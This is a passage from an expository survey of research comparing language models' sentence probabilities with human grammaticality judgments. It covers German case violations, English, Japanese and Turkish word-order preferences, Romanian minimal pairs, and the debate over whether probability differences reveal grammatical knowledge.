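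Averaged over all the sets, BERT reached 0.82, DistilBERT 0.75, people 0.63, the LSTM 0.57 and the n-gram models 0.51. An earlier version of the study had only one rating for each of 2,750 sentences and compared all the acceptable sentences of a template with all its violations. Its results were similar, with 0.58 for people and 0.56 for the LSTM.

### Unusual orders and implausible roles

An average of 0.63 is surprisingly low for people judging their own language. Rochereau and colleagues suspected that some raters had not paid attention, since a good sentence and a bad one can differ by a single letter, as with *der* and *den*. But people scored 0.99 when the cases came in the usual order and the roles were plausible. They could clearly spot a doubled case, so most of the shortfall must come from sentences with an unusual case order or implausible roles.

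Part of it comes from word order. Kempen and Harbusch's *Comparing Linguistic Judgments and Corpus Frequencies as Windows on Grammatical Competence* lists ratings Keller collected for all six orders and how many times each order occurs in two collections of written German. The table shows these alongside the AUCs from Rochereau and colleagues, averaged over the three kinds of violation.

| Order of cases | Acceptability rating | Clauses found in text | AUC, people | AUC, LSTM | AUC, BERT |
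|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nominative, dative, accusative | 0.21 | 54 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| nominative, accusative, dative | 0.10 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| dative, nominative, accusative | −0.07 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| accusative, nominative, dative | −0.20 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| dative, accusative, nominative | −0.27 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| accusative, dative, nominative | −0.27 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

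The ratings are logarithms to base 10, so Keller's participants gave the best order about three times the score of the worst. In the study by Rochereau and colleagues, people were close to guessing when the subject came last. A rater who already gives a clause a low score for its order has little room to mark it down for a wrong case. A doubled nominative can even make an unusual clause look more normal. Changing "den Brief dem Offizier der Soldat" to "der Brief dem Offizier der Soldat" puts a nominative at the front, where German readers expect one.

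Linguists disagree about whether all six orders are grammatical. In *Constraints on Argument Linearization in German*, Ellsiepen and Bader take the usual view that all six are grammatical but not equally acceptable. Kempen and Harbusch doubt that an order speakers practically never use can be part of their grammar. They suggest that people rate such a clause by comparing it with the version they would have produced, so a middling rating may reflect only its similarity to that version.

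The zeros in the table apply only to clauses with three full noun phrases. When the indirect object is a pronoun, an object before the subject is quite ordinary, and the same texts have 29 clauses of the type "that him-DATIVE the producer the actor proposes". Keller found that the preference for one order over another also depended on the preceding question, such as "What's new?" or "Who will buy the car?" The sentences in the test by Rochereau and colleagues had no such context, which probably made the rarer orders seem worse than they would in a real text.

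The other source of difficulty is meaning. People's AUC was 0.79 when the nouns kept their original roles or only the sender and recipient swapped, but it averaged 0.56 when the thing sent became the sender or the recipient. The LSTM's AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.53 and BERT's from 0.96 to 0.75. In the earlier version of the study, other participants rated how meaningful the acceptable sentences were. Those with the original roles averaged 5.33 out of 10 and the rest 3.61. The instruction to ignore meaning evidently did not work completely.

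The preferred order also depends on what the nouns mean. Keller's participants preferred the dative before the accusative, whereas those in the earlier version of the study rated clauses with the accusative first highest. Ellsiepen and Bader's results suggest why. They asked 64 students to rate clauses such as "that someone brought the educator the report", in which the dative is a person and the accusative a thing. Putting the dative first raised the rating by 0.29 standard deviations. When the accusative was also a person, as in "brought the educator the boy", it raised the rating by only 0.13. Part of the usual preference for putting the dative first therefore comes from a preference for mentioning people before things. Rochereau and colleagues gave every noun every case equally often, so mentioning people first no longer favoured the dative in their sentences.

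### Clauses with two subjects

The models differ most from people in how they respond to the three kinds of violation.

| AUC | Doubled nominative | Doubled accusative | Doubled dative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| LSTM | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| BERT | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| DistilBERT | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Word-pair counts | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

The LSTM's score of 0.39 means it usually gave a higher probability to a clause with two subjects than to the correct clause. Rochereau and colleagues attribute this to how often each case occurs. Nearly every German clause has a nominative, fewer have an accusative, and fewer still have a dative. Doubling the nominative replaces a rarer form with a more common one, which raises the probability of the sentence, while doubling the dative does the reverse.

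Suppose that, regardless of context, *der* has a surprisal of 5 bits, *den* 6 and *dem* 7. Changing "dem Offizier" to "der Offizier" gives the faulty clause a 2-bit advantage, which the model's grammatical knowledge has to outweigh. A model that used only these frequencies would lose both comparisons with doubled nominatives, win one of the two with doubled accusatives, and win both with doubled datives, for an overall AUC of exactly 0.5. The word-pair model, which has no information about what a verb requires, shows roughly this pattern. The LSTM shows a weaker form of it, so its 0.84 on doubled datives is not good evidence of grammatical knowledge.

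Because the articles differ, correcting for word frequency could change the results, but Rochereau and colleagues tried this on the LSTM and found no improvement. This may be because the correction helps with doubled nominatives but removes the advantage that word frequency gives the LSTM on doubled datives, leaving the average about the same.

Frequency cannot be the only cause. On doubled nominatives, the LSTM's AUC was 0.70 when the acceptable clause had the order nominative, dative, accusative, but 0.15 when the order was accusative, nominative, dative. Both orders use the same articles, so overall article frequency does not explain the difference. The LSTM must also have learned where each case usually occurs, and it seems to have scored clauses higher when they began with a nominative, even if another nominative followed.

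### Scores above the human average

BERT's AUC is far above the LSTM's, but the two models were scored with different formulas, so some of BERT's lead may come from the scoring method. BERT predicts each article with the final verb visible, and its pseudo-log-likelihood can count a violation twice. In "der Offizier der Brief", each *der* makes the other less expected, and BERT predicts each with the other visible. The LSTM can only penalise the second one. BERT and DistilBERT were scored with the same method, so the comparison between them does not have this problem.

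BERT also scored well above people, especially on the orders that people liked least. With the order accusative, dative, nominative, its AUC was 0.81 and theirs was 0.55. This is a success if the aim is to test whether a model has learned that each case may occur only once in these clauses, but a mismatch if the aim is to predict which sentences people accept, because people hardly distinguished these clauses from the faulty ones. The human figure probably also understates what German speakers know, since a forced choice between two clauses would have drawn their attention to the case endings.

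The sentences in a minimal variation set keep their nouns in the same order, so the AUC measures only whether BERT scores sentences with correct case higher within that order. A high AUC therefore does not mean that BERT treats the unusual orders as acceptable. The study contains only case violations, so it tests whether a model can still detect them after the arguments have moved, not whether it can tell a good word order from a bad one.

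### Later tests on case and word order

The LSTM, BERT and DistilBERT are now old models, and other tests soon gave better results on German case. *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests* (2020) includes sentences in which the subject does not come first and the model has to recognise it by its case. Two German transformers were 85% and 97% accurate. This task is easier than Rochereau and colleagues' because it does not combine every argument order with every assignment of roles.

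Objects come first much more often in German main clauses than in the subordinate clauses that Kempen and Harbusch counted. *Can current NLI systems handle German word order?* (2023) cites a figure of about 14% for how often the object comes first in main clauses with an accusative object. But in a set of German training sentences translated from English, the object came first in only 698 of 38,090 such clauses (1.8%). A model trained on a lot of translated text may therefore have less exposure to free word order than a German reader.

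A preference for the nominative also appears in newer work on Georgian. In the test by Gallagher and Heyer, when a model wrongly rejected the dative, it chose the nominative rather than the ergative 83.2% of the time. When it wrongly rejected the ergative, it chose the nominative 74.4% of the time. The nominative is only slightly more frequent than the dative in their treebank (11,438 occurrences against 10,034), so frequency alone does not explain such a strong preference. Their best model, mGPT-ka, was much less affected and was right at least 78% of the time on each of the seven sets, including 100% on dative objects.

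Basar and Bisazza (2026) found a related problem in Turkish, which uses suffixes to express case and much else. If some suffixes occur more often in a test's acceptable sentences than in its unacceptable ones, this imbalance may significantly affect the results. Rochereau and colleagues avoided the problem in their overall average by including every substitution of one case for another, but it could still affect any result for a single doubled case.

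Evidence is mixed on whether models cope better with reordering in languages that mark case. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) measured how well two multilingual masked models predict words in scrambled sentences. Swapping the main arguments reduced accuracy somewhat less in German than in English, probably because German articles and endings still show the roles. Scrambling all the words brought accuracy close to zero in every language, including Russian, which has a rich case system. However, some of the loss may come from scrambled text being ungrammatical rather than from the missing information about order.

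*Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) trained identical models on the European Parliament's proceedings in ten languages, five with fairly fixed word order and five with fairly free order, using both normal text and text with altered word order. As a group, the free-order languages were no more robust to shuffling than the fixed-order ones. *TurBLiMP* (2025), a set of Turkish minimal pairs, includes versions of its sentences in different word orders, and even the best models lost accuracy on these versions. Turkish marks case and allows very flexible word order, so this test is closer to the German one than shuffling is.

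Recent models do very well on some other German contrasts. The twelve multilingual models tested by Güven and colleagues averaged about 98% on 428 German pairs with polarity items. Case has received less attention. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) points out that MultiBLiMP, the largest multilingual collection of minimal pairs, covers 101 languages, but its Ukrainian pairs test only subject-verb agreement, which current models already handle well. High scores on agreement do not show whether a model would detect that a clause has two subjects.

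## Preferences between alternative word orders in English and other languages

Speakers often prefer one word order even when both are acceptable, unlike in the German study, where one clause in every comparison was ungrammatical. English speakers can say "Kim gave up the habit" or "Kim gave the habit up". When the object is longer, as in "Kim gave the habit that was preventing success in the workplace up", most people prefer "up" next to the verb. Neither order breaks a rule, so there is no critical word to test, but whole-sentence scores still show which order a model makes more probable and by how much.

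### Four English alternations

Futrell and Levy (2018), in *Do RNNs learn human-like abstract word order preferences?*, compared total sentence surprisal for four alternations:

| Alternation | One order | The other order |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy noun phrase shift | The publisher announced a book on Thursday | The publisher announced on Thursday a book |
| Particle shift | Kim gave up the habit | Kim gave the habit up |
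| Dative | The man gave the woman the book | The man gave the book to the woman |
| Genitive | the woman's house | the house of the woman |

"Announced on Thursday a book" sounds bad, but the same order sounds much better with a long ("heavy") noun phrase, as in "announced on Thursday a new book from a famous author who always produced bestsellers". Earlier research had found that short phrases tend to come before long ones in all four alternations. Definite phrases such as "the book" also tend to come before indefinite ones such as "a book", and phrases for people or animals tend to come before phrases for things.

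Futrell and Levy tested two LSTMs. The larger, from Google, was trained on about a billion words, and the smaller, the English model of Gulordava and colleagues, was trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia. For comparison, they used a 5-gram model trained on the same text as the larger LSTM. They also had 55 native speakers rate the sentences from 1 to 5, and took the ratings for particle shift from an earlier experiment with 156 people.

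### A difference of differences

The preference for the standard order is the surprisal of the shifted order minus the surprisal of the standard order. A researcher needs four sentences to find out how the length of the noun phrase affects this preference. The surprisals below are invented.

| Noun phrase | Standard order (bits) | Shifted order (bits) | Preference for the standard order (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
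| a book | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| a new book from a famous author who always produced bestsellers | 130 | 138 | 8 |

The sentences with the long phrase have about 70 more bits of surprisal, since they contain nine more words. This does not affect the last column, because the two orders of a sentence contain the same words. Both preferences include whatever makes the shifted order unusual in general, for instance that an object normally follows its verb directly. A second subtraction removes this penalty, as in the test of fillers and gaps, and leaves the effect of length:

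Effect of length = [S(shifted, short) − S(standard, short)] − [S(shifted, long) − S(standard, long)]

Here the effect is 12 − 8 = 4 bits. A positive value means that a long noun phrase makes the shifted order relatively more probable. Futrell and Levy describe the effect they predict as positive, but their printed formula reverses the two orders, which would make it negative. The definition here follows their text.

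The subtraction should use totals rather than per-word averages, because dividing by length shrinks a difference more in a long sentence. If the preference were 12 bits in both rows, dividing by 7 and 16 words would give 1.7 and 0.75 bits per word, and the long phrase would wrongly seem to weaken the preference.

The design also helps when one order has an extra word. In the dative alternation, "to" adds to the total surprisal of "gave the book to the woman" whether the phrases are short or long, so the second subtraction removes most of its effect. But the design cannot remove an influence present in only one of the four sentences. In "a famous author who always produced bestsellers on Thursday", "on Thursday" could describe when the author produced bestsellers. That misreading may make the standard order with the long phrase look worse for reasons other than length.

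### Short phrases before long ones

The effect of length went in the expected direction in all three models:

| Effect of a long noun phrase (bits) | Large LSTM | Small LSTM | 5-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noun phrase shift | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Particle shift | 16.9 | 7.8 | 4.1 |

An effect of 4 bits changes the odds between the two orders by a factor of 16, and one of 16.9 bits changes them by a factor of more than 100,000. In heavy noun phrase shift, the long phrase weakened the preference for the standard order, but on average the models still gave that order higher probability and the human raters still preferred it.

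The 5-gram model's results show how much of an effect could come from short, familiar sequences. Some of the particle shift effect evidently does, perhaps because "up" seldom follows "in the workplace", but both LSTMs showed a significantly larger effect than the 5-gram model. In heavy noun phrase shift, only the large LSTM did. The comparison between the large LSTM and the 5-gram model is the cleanest because they learned from the same text. Futrell and Levy add that people showed the heavy-shift effect more strongly than any model, but this is hard to judge because bits and rating points have no common scale.

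The dative sentences used eight verbs like "give" and eight like "throw". A relative clause lengthened the recipient, the thing given, or both. A long recipient favoured the version with "to", as in "gave the book to a woman who was waiting patiently in the hallway", and a long description of the book favoured the version without "to". Both effects were significant in all three models and in the human ratings. In the genitive alternation, a long possessor also favoured "of" in every model and in people.

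### Animacy and definiteness

The models matched people less well on the other two influences. In particle shift, people preferred "up" at the end when a short object was animate, as Futrell and Levy had expected from earlier research, but the effect reversed for long objects. The large LSTM had a similar reversal, but animacy had no statistically significant effect in any model.

In the dative alternation, the models matched the linguistic literature more closely than the participants did. A definite recipient made both LSTMs favour the version without "to", which puts the recipient first, but definiteness had no significant effect on human ratings of the same sentences. In the genitive alternation, an animate possessor favoured "the woman's house" over "the house of the woman", and this effect was significant in both LSTMs but not in the 5-gram model. Definiteness had no significant effect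 on the genitive in people or in any model.

The dative and genitive experiments had only 16 items each, so they may have missed small effects. The length results are much firmer, and they reflect more than word counting, since the LSTMs had to identify where each phrase ended.

### Verbs that resist one order

With some verbs, only one order is normally acceptable. "She donated the books to the library" is fine, but "She donated the library the books" is not, even though "give" allows both orders. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, measured this preference for 80 dative verbs in 14 models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. For each verb, they subtracted the mean surprisal per word of the more common order from that of the rarer one.

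In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the difference averaged 2.41 bits per word for verbs that occur in one pattern at least 80% of the time, 1.12 bits for verbs with a weaker bias, and 0.33 bits for verbs that use both patterns about equally. The differences for individual verbs correlated at 0.79 with people's preferences, taken from an existing set of 50,000 forced choices. The correlation was 0.61 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.83 for the largest LLaMA-2. Model preferences can therefore vary gradually from none to near-prohibition, much as human judgments do.

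Averaging per word favours the version with "to", as in the earlier example about Anna and Tom. This exaggerates the difference for "donate", which normally takes "to", and shrinks it for "cost", which normally does not.

Guo and colleagues also tested two theories of where these restrictions come from. The first is that learners reject "donated the library the books" because they keep encountering "donated the books to the library" in contexts where either pattern would work. The second is that new uses of a verb sound wrong to learners simply because they have heard the verb often, in whatever pattern. The researchers compared 20 verbs that have one dominant alternative pattern with 20 equally frequent verbs that do not. In the same LLaMA-2 model, the difference was 2.36 bits per word for the first group and 0.91 for the second, which favours the first theory as an account of what the model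 learned.

### Adjective order and phrase scores

"Large wooden box" sounds better than "wooden large box", but the second order is possible when a speaker wants to contrast materials: "Take a WOODEN large box, not a plastic one." Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024), in *Black Big Boxes*, collected 9,396 English phrases with two adjectives, swapped the adjectives and compared the probabilities. They did not score the complete sentence. If c is the text before the phrase, A and B are the adjectives in their original order and N is the noun, the measure is

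log P(A B N | c) − log P(B A N | c)

A phrase score lies between a word probe and a whole-sentence score. If the text before the phrase is the same in both versions, its probability cancels, so the phrase score leaves out only the effect of the order on the words after the noun. This avoids distortion by those words but also misses any sign that a bad order has made them harder to predict. The text before the phrase can change with the order, as when "a full athletic scholarship" becomes "an athletic full scholarship". The article is part of that text, c in the formula, so the score ignores the difference in probability between "a" and "an".

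The models were eight versions of Pythia, a family of open models. The smallest preferred the original order in 85.0% of phrases and the largest in 91.7%. Accuracy levelled off at 1 billion parameters, but the average strength of the preference kept growing. The 2026 version of the paper adds four newer models, from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 families, which scored between 89% and 91%. Accuracy here means agreement with the order the writer chose, so some of the roughly 10% of phrases counted as errors may be ones for which both orders are equally good.

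Jumelet and colleagues also found that most of the preference arose at the second adjective, and a good deal at the noun. When only "The" came before the phrase, the two possible first adjectives were equally probable on average, so comparing single-word probabilities where the two orders first differ would have shown no preference. When the full opening of the sentence came before the phrase, there was a small preference at the first adjective too.

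To find out how much of this preference comes from familiar word pairs, the researchers counted the adjective pairs in Pythia's training text. The more common order there matched the original order 86.8% of the time. Only 39 of the 9,396 adjective pairs never occurred in that text, too few to test the models on new pairs, so they tested versions of the models saved during training. At best, these versions preferred the original order for about 85% of the pairs that had not yet appeared in their training text in either order. Pair frequency explains much of the preference, but the models also extend it to new pairs.

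The preceding text also strengthened the preference for the original order in 65.1% of phrases, while a random opening from another sentence did so in only 39.6%. Part of the effect came from the word directly before the phrase, and part from earlier adjectives and nouns related in meaning.

### Learning an order without examples

A model trained on thousands of phrases like "two fluffy dogs" may simply be reproducing them when it prefers that order to "fluffy two dogs". In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) therefore removed direct evidence of word order from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They searched for noun phrases that combined at least two of a demonstrative (such as "these"), a number and an adjective, and replaced each sentence containing one with versions that kept a single modifier. For example, a sentence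 about "these two dogs" became one sentence about "these dogs" and another about "two dogs".

The order of modifiers in a noun phrase tends to follow the phrase's meaning. In "two fluffy dogs", "fluffy" describes the dogs and "two" counts the fluffy dogs, so the adjective is more closely tied in meaning to the noun and stands next to it. A survey of 576 languages found that 472 follow this principle. People also prefer such orders when they learn an invented language from phrases with only one modifier each.

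Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld trained models of three sizes, five times each, and used the same kind of phrase score to test them on 150 pairs.

| Parameters | Expected order preferred | Demonstrative with number | Perplexity, expected order | Perplexity, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 million | 76.0% | 94% | 141.0 | 155.2 |
| 110 million | 73.3% | 94% | 138.6 | 150.9 |
| 350 million | 70.0% | 80% | 143.7 | 152.9 |

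The perplexities cover the complete sentences, including words that the phrase scores leave out. They agree with the phrase scores, so the later words did not reverse the effect. But the perplexities are averages, so they do not show in how many pairs the complete sentence with the expected order was more probable.

The models strongly preferred the expected order when a demonstrative was combined with a number, as in "these two dogs". For the other two combinations, demonstrative with adjective and number with adjective, they chose the expected order in only 63% to 67% of pairs. People learning an invented language usually prefer the expected order most strongly for demonstratives with adjectives, the combination for which the models' preference was weakest.

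The filter did not count "the" and "a" as modifiers, so the training text still had indirect evidence such as "the two dogs", where a number follows a word much like "these". This may have helped the models with "these two dogs". But the text also had phrases like "the fluffy dogs", which should have helped just as much with "these fluffy dogs", and the models did badly on that order.

Another possible source of the preference is that adjectives are more closely tied to particular nouns than numbers and demonstratives are. For example, "fluffy" goes with dogs but not with treaties, while "two" goes with almost anything. The training text showed this pattern, but the strength of these ties predicted the models' choice for individual phrases only 52% to 54% of the time, and the source of the preference is still unknown.

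### Order in Japanese

Japanese allows many more word orders than English. The verb comes last, and particles after the nouns mark their roles, so the teacher, the student and the book in "A teacher gave a student a book" can come in any order. In *Language Models as an Alternative Evaluator of Word Order Hypotheses* (2020), Kuribayashi, Ito and colleagues asked whether language models could help linguists find the normal order.

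They scored each complete sentence twice, with one model that reads left to right and another that reads right to left, and multiplied the two probabilities. Two perfect models would give the sentence the same probability, so multiplying would not change which word order scored higher. With real models, multiplying makes the result depend less on the weaknesses of one direction.

To compare the models with people, the researchers took 10,000 sentences from the web, scrambled each one and asked ten people which version was better. The models' choices correlated at about 0.9 with the majority's. However, the researchers kept only the 2,600 or so pairs on which at least nine of the ten agreed, so the result doesn't show how well the models handle less clear cases.

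Further tests examined the order of the recipient and the thing given. The models' preferred order varied from verb to verb, and for some verbs the thing given usually came first, whereas some linguists hold that the recipient comes first with every verb. Across 620 verbs, the share of sentences with the thing first correlated at about 0.9 with counts from a large collection of text. The models also put the thing first more often when its destination was a place, such as a school, than when it was a person, such as a teacher. German speakers similarly prefer to mention people before things. However, agreement with text counts is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because a language model learns from how often each order occurs in text.

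Language models tend to move long phrases towards the beginning of a sentence in Japanese, but towards the end in English. Kuribayashi and colleagues looked at about 9,500 Japanese sentences in which the models moved the longest phrase away from its usual place. One pair of models moved it towards the beginning in 5,640 cases and towards the end in 3,754, and the other pair gave similar figures. Japanese speakers also tend to put long phrases first. Both patterns keep the verb close to the phrases that belong to it, since the verb comes early in English and last in Japanese. Futrell and Levy suggest that LSTMs may favour such short distances because their memory of earlier words is imperfect. The difference between the two languages could arise because the models copied each language's usual word order from text, or because they have a general bias towards keeping related words together.

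Kuribayashi and colleagues recommend using models to narrow down hypotheses and then testing the remaining ones on people. Otherwise, they warn, there is "a danger of confusing LM artifacts with language facts".

### Six orders in Turkish

Turkish allows all six orders of subject (S), object (O) and verb (V). Like the German study, *TurBLiMP* uses pairs of sentences with the same word order, one of which gives an object the wrong case. The results show whether an unusual order makes the mistake harder to detect, but they do not compare the orders with each other. The table gives the average difference between good and bad sentences with a single object, in standardised ratings for people and in log probability for the models. EuroLLM is a multilingual left-to-right model and BERTurk is a Turkish masked model.

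| Order | Share in speech | Share in writing | People | EuroLLM | BERTurk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOV | 48% | 59.5% | 1.98 | 5.24 | 13.41 |
| SVO | 25% | 5.9% | 1.92 | 3.40 | 10.24 |
| OVS | 13% | 22.4% | 1.70 | 4.39 | 13.44 |
| OSV | 8% | 4.5% | 1.81 | 2.77 | 11.92 |
| VSO | 6% | 6.8% | 1.68 | 2.42 | 7.87 |
| VOS | 0% | 0.9% | 1.75 | 2.83 | 10.16 |

The two models' scores are on different scales, but the patterns within each column can still be compared. The difference fell by 15% for people and by more than half for EuroLLM from the best order to the worst. Both models did well on OVS, which is common in writing, while people did better on SVO, the second most common order in speech. Models trained on written text may therefore be good at different orders from those speakers handle best.

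Two other sets in *TurBLiMP* do compare one order with another, and in each set one of the two orders is unacceptable. The first tests the rule that the object of a subordinate clause cannot come directly after that clause's verb. Every model trained on at least 100 megabytes of text chose the acceptable order in more than 98% of pairs.

The second set concerns sentences that mean "Pelin chose the jacket and Cem chose the trousers" but have the verb only once, at the end. Both halves must then have the same order:

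| | Word for word |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | jacket Pelin and trousers Cem chose |
| Unacceptable | jacket Pelin and Cem trousers chose |

Turkish speakers clearly distinguished the two versions, but the models' accuracy ranged from 14.9% to 87.5%. The lowest score came from a small model trained on 1,000 megabytes of Turkish, while a related model trained on a tenth as much text scored 68.0%. A likely reason is that the unacceptable version ends in subject-object-verb order, the most common order in Turkish, and contains the ordinary-looking sequence "Pelin and Cem". If so, a general preference for that order outweighed the rule about parallel halves, and more training text may have strengthened the preference.

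### Word order and extraction in Romanian

Each word-order pair in *BLiMP-RO* contains one sentence meant to be ungrammatical, so the pairs test rules rather than preferences. People chose the sentence meant to be grammatical 97.9% of the time. Two models trained on large amounts of Romanian text, the left-to-right RoGPT2 and the masked RoBERT, reached 91.9% and 95.4%.

Those averages combine two kinds of test. Eight of the thirteen phenomena concern matters such as where a demonstrative or an auxiliary verb goes, and the other five concern extraction from islands, like the English questions in BLiMP.

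| | People | RoGPT2 | RoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of auxiliary and verb | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Placement of demonstratives | 94.3% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Placement of the definite article | 98.5% | 93.1% | 97.7% |
| Extraction from coordinations | 99.2% | 95.9% | 93.4% |
| Extraction from embedded questions | 98.2% | 75.4% | 79.2% |
| Extraction from adjuncts | 99.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |

Both models average about 99% on the eight phenomena without extraction. On the five with extraction, RoGPT2 averages 81% and RoBERT 89%. RoGPT2 was barely better than guessing on extraction from adjuncts, which are optional parts of a sentence, such as "before kissing Judy" in the BLiMP question about Colleen. People found the adjunct pairs among the easiest in the set.

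## When a difference in probability shows a difference in grammaticality

When a language model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, researchers usually conclude that it has learned something about the rule the other sentence breaks. Some linguists reject this conclusion, because a model trained only to predict text may be unable to separate grammar from everything else that affects probability.

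### Likely errors and unlikely sentences

Chomsky's second example, after the colorless green ideas, was that a speaker may never have come across "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", yet knows immediately that only "whale" is grammatical of the two. He also imagined ranking all word sequences of a given length by how closely they match the statistics of English, and expected to find grammatical and ungrammatical sequences "scattered throughout the list". He thought counting word classes instead of words would not help, because speakers also accept new sequences of classes, such as a longer row of adjectives before "house" than anyone has used. He did not rule out a more elaborate relation between statistics and grammar, but he knew of no proposal without obvious flaws.

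Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, applied the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality to chatbots. People can tell an unlikely sentence from an ungrammatical one, but on Katzir's view a language model can judge a sentence only by its likelihood, so it will tend to prefer a likely but ungrammatical continuation to an unlikely but grammatical one.

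Katzir gave GPT-4 the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. GPT-4 chose "are", although the subject, "duck", is singular. Later models might answer correctly, but Katzir holds that the distinction between likely and grammatical would still be "entirely foreign" to them.

The example uses the model's stated opinion instead of its measured probabilities, and the two options are different verbs. Suppose that after this opening a model assigns 4% to "is", 1% to "are", 0.004% to "destroys" and 0.001% to "destroy". The ungrammatical "are" is then 250 times as probable as the grammatical "destroys", yet the correct form of each verb is four times as probable as the wrong one. So a model can assign a higher probability to "are" than to "destroys" and still have learned agreement. The example still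 supports Katzir's narrower point that the more probable of two continuations need not be the grammatical one.

The same thing happens with complete sentences. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares "The key to the cabinets are on the table", a common type of agreement mistake, with a grammatical sentence about a key to the cabinets that was too rusty to fit into the keyhole. GPT-2 apparently gave the ungrammatical sentence 146 trillion times the probability of the grammatical one, a difference of about 47 bits. The paper has this the other way round, but that must be a slip, since its argument needs the ungrammatical sentence to be more probable and the grammatical sentence is twice as long. Much of the gap probably comes from that extra length.

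### The argument from a missing threshold

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object to comparing sentences in pairs. They had earlier asked three models directly whether sentences were grammatical and found the answers close to chance. Jennifer Hu and others then compared the probabilities of paired sentences and reported near-perfect performance. Leivada and colleagues reply that this replaces the original question with an easier one. They argue that whether a sentence breaks a rule does not depend on any other sentence, and note that people in the original experiment judged sentences one at a time. They also argue that if surprisal is informative about grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

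Leivada and colleagues looked for the best probability threshold in the data from the pair experiment and found that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily. Even this threshold classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for one version of GPT-3 and 58% for another, compared with 59% and 56% when the models were asked directly. The threshold figures also overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they were classifying. In a companion article, they conclude that a model that needs a comparison to tell good sentences from bad already differs from people.

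A later test used pairs but included other kinds of bad sentence. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compares 50 ordinary sentences with 50 less frequent grammatical sentences, 50 ungrammatical sentences with reversed word order, 50 pragmatically odd sentences and 50 semantically odd ones. If low probability were a sign of ungrammaticality, surprisal should have jumped specifically for the ungrammatical sentences. The paper concludes that probabilities do not reliably separate possible from impossible language.

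### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues agree that no probability threshold separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but they deny that this counts against comparing sentences in pairs. Futrell (2026) takes the same position in lecture slides and adds that probability theory gives no reason to expect such a threshold.

The earlier argument against a cut-off relied on the infinite number of grammatical sentences. It does not explain why the overlap is so large in a small test set of short sentences. To explain that, Hu and colleagues start from how people produce text. A writer has a message m and either expresses it according to the rules (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is the sum over all the ways it could have come about:

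P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over every message m and both values of g. P(m) is the probability that someone wants to convey m, P(g | m) is the probability that they do so correctly or incorrectly, depending on g, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is the string s.

To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct expression and each grammatical string expresses exactly one message. They count the choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" are two messages even though they describe the same event. A string is grammatical if it is the correct expression of some message, and ungrammatical otherwise.

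The error model assumes that mistakes are rare and that a faulty sentence usually resembles the intended one. Let ε be the probability of an error, K the number of different errors possible at each step, and d the number of errors that separate the string from the correct expression of m. Then

P(s | m, g = 0) ≈ [(1 − ε) ÷ K] × (ε ÷ K)^(d − 1)

Multiplying this by the probability of making an error at all, which is about ε, gives roughly (ε ÷ K)^d. Each error therefore multiplies the probability by ε ÷ K. If ε is 1/128 and K is 8, each error makes a string 1,024 times less probable and adds 10 bits of surprisal.

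### The eight moon sentences

Hu and colleagues illustrate the framework with the eight strings formed by combining "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". On Earth, people have most reason to talk about the one moon, less to talk about some moon or other, and least to talk about several. In the table, these three messages have invented surprisals of 20, 24 and 33 bits, and each error adds 10 bits.

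| String | Main source | Errors | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | itself | 0 | 20 |
| A moon emerges | itself | 0 | 24 |
| The moons emerge | itself | 0 | 33 |
| *The moon emerge | The moon emerges | 1 | 30 |
| *The moons emerges | The moon emerges | 1 | 30 |
| *A moon emerge | A moon emerges | 1 | 34 |
| *A moons emerges | A moon emerges | 1 | 34 |
| *A moons emerge | The moons emerge, or A moon emerges | 1 or 2 | about 42 |

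The last string could have come from an improbable message with one error (43 bits) or from a more probable message with two errors (44 bits). Adding the two probabilities gives a surprisal of about 42 bits.

The grammatical strings have less surprisal on average, but the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" has 3 bits less than "The moons emerge". GPT-2's surprisals for the eight strings followed the same pattern.

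The reason for using matched pairs follows from a subtraction. For a grammatical string s with message m, nearly all the probability comes from people who express m correctly. For an ungrammatical string s′ that is one error away from the correct expression of m′, nearly all of it comes from people who make that error:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m′) + log(ε ÷ K)

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ [log P(m) − log P(m′)] + log(K ÷ ε)

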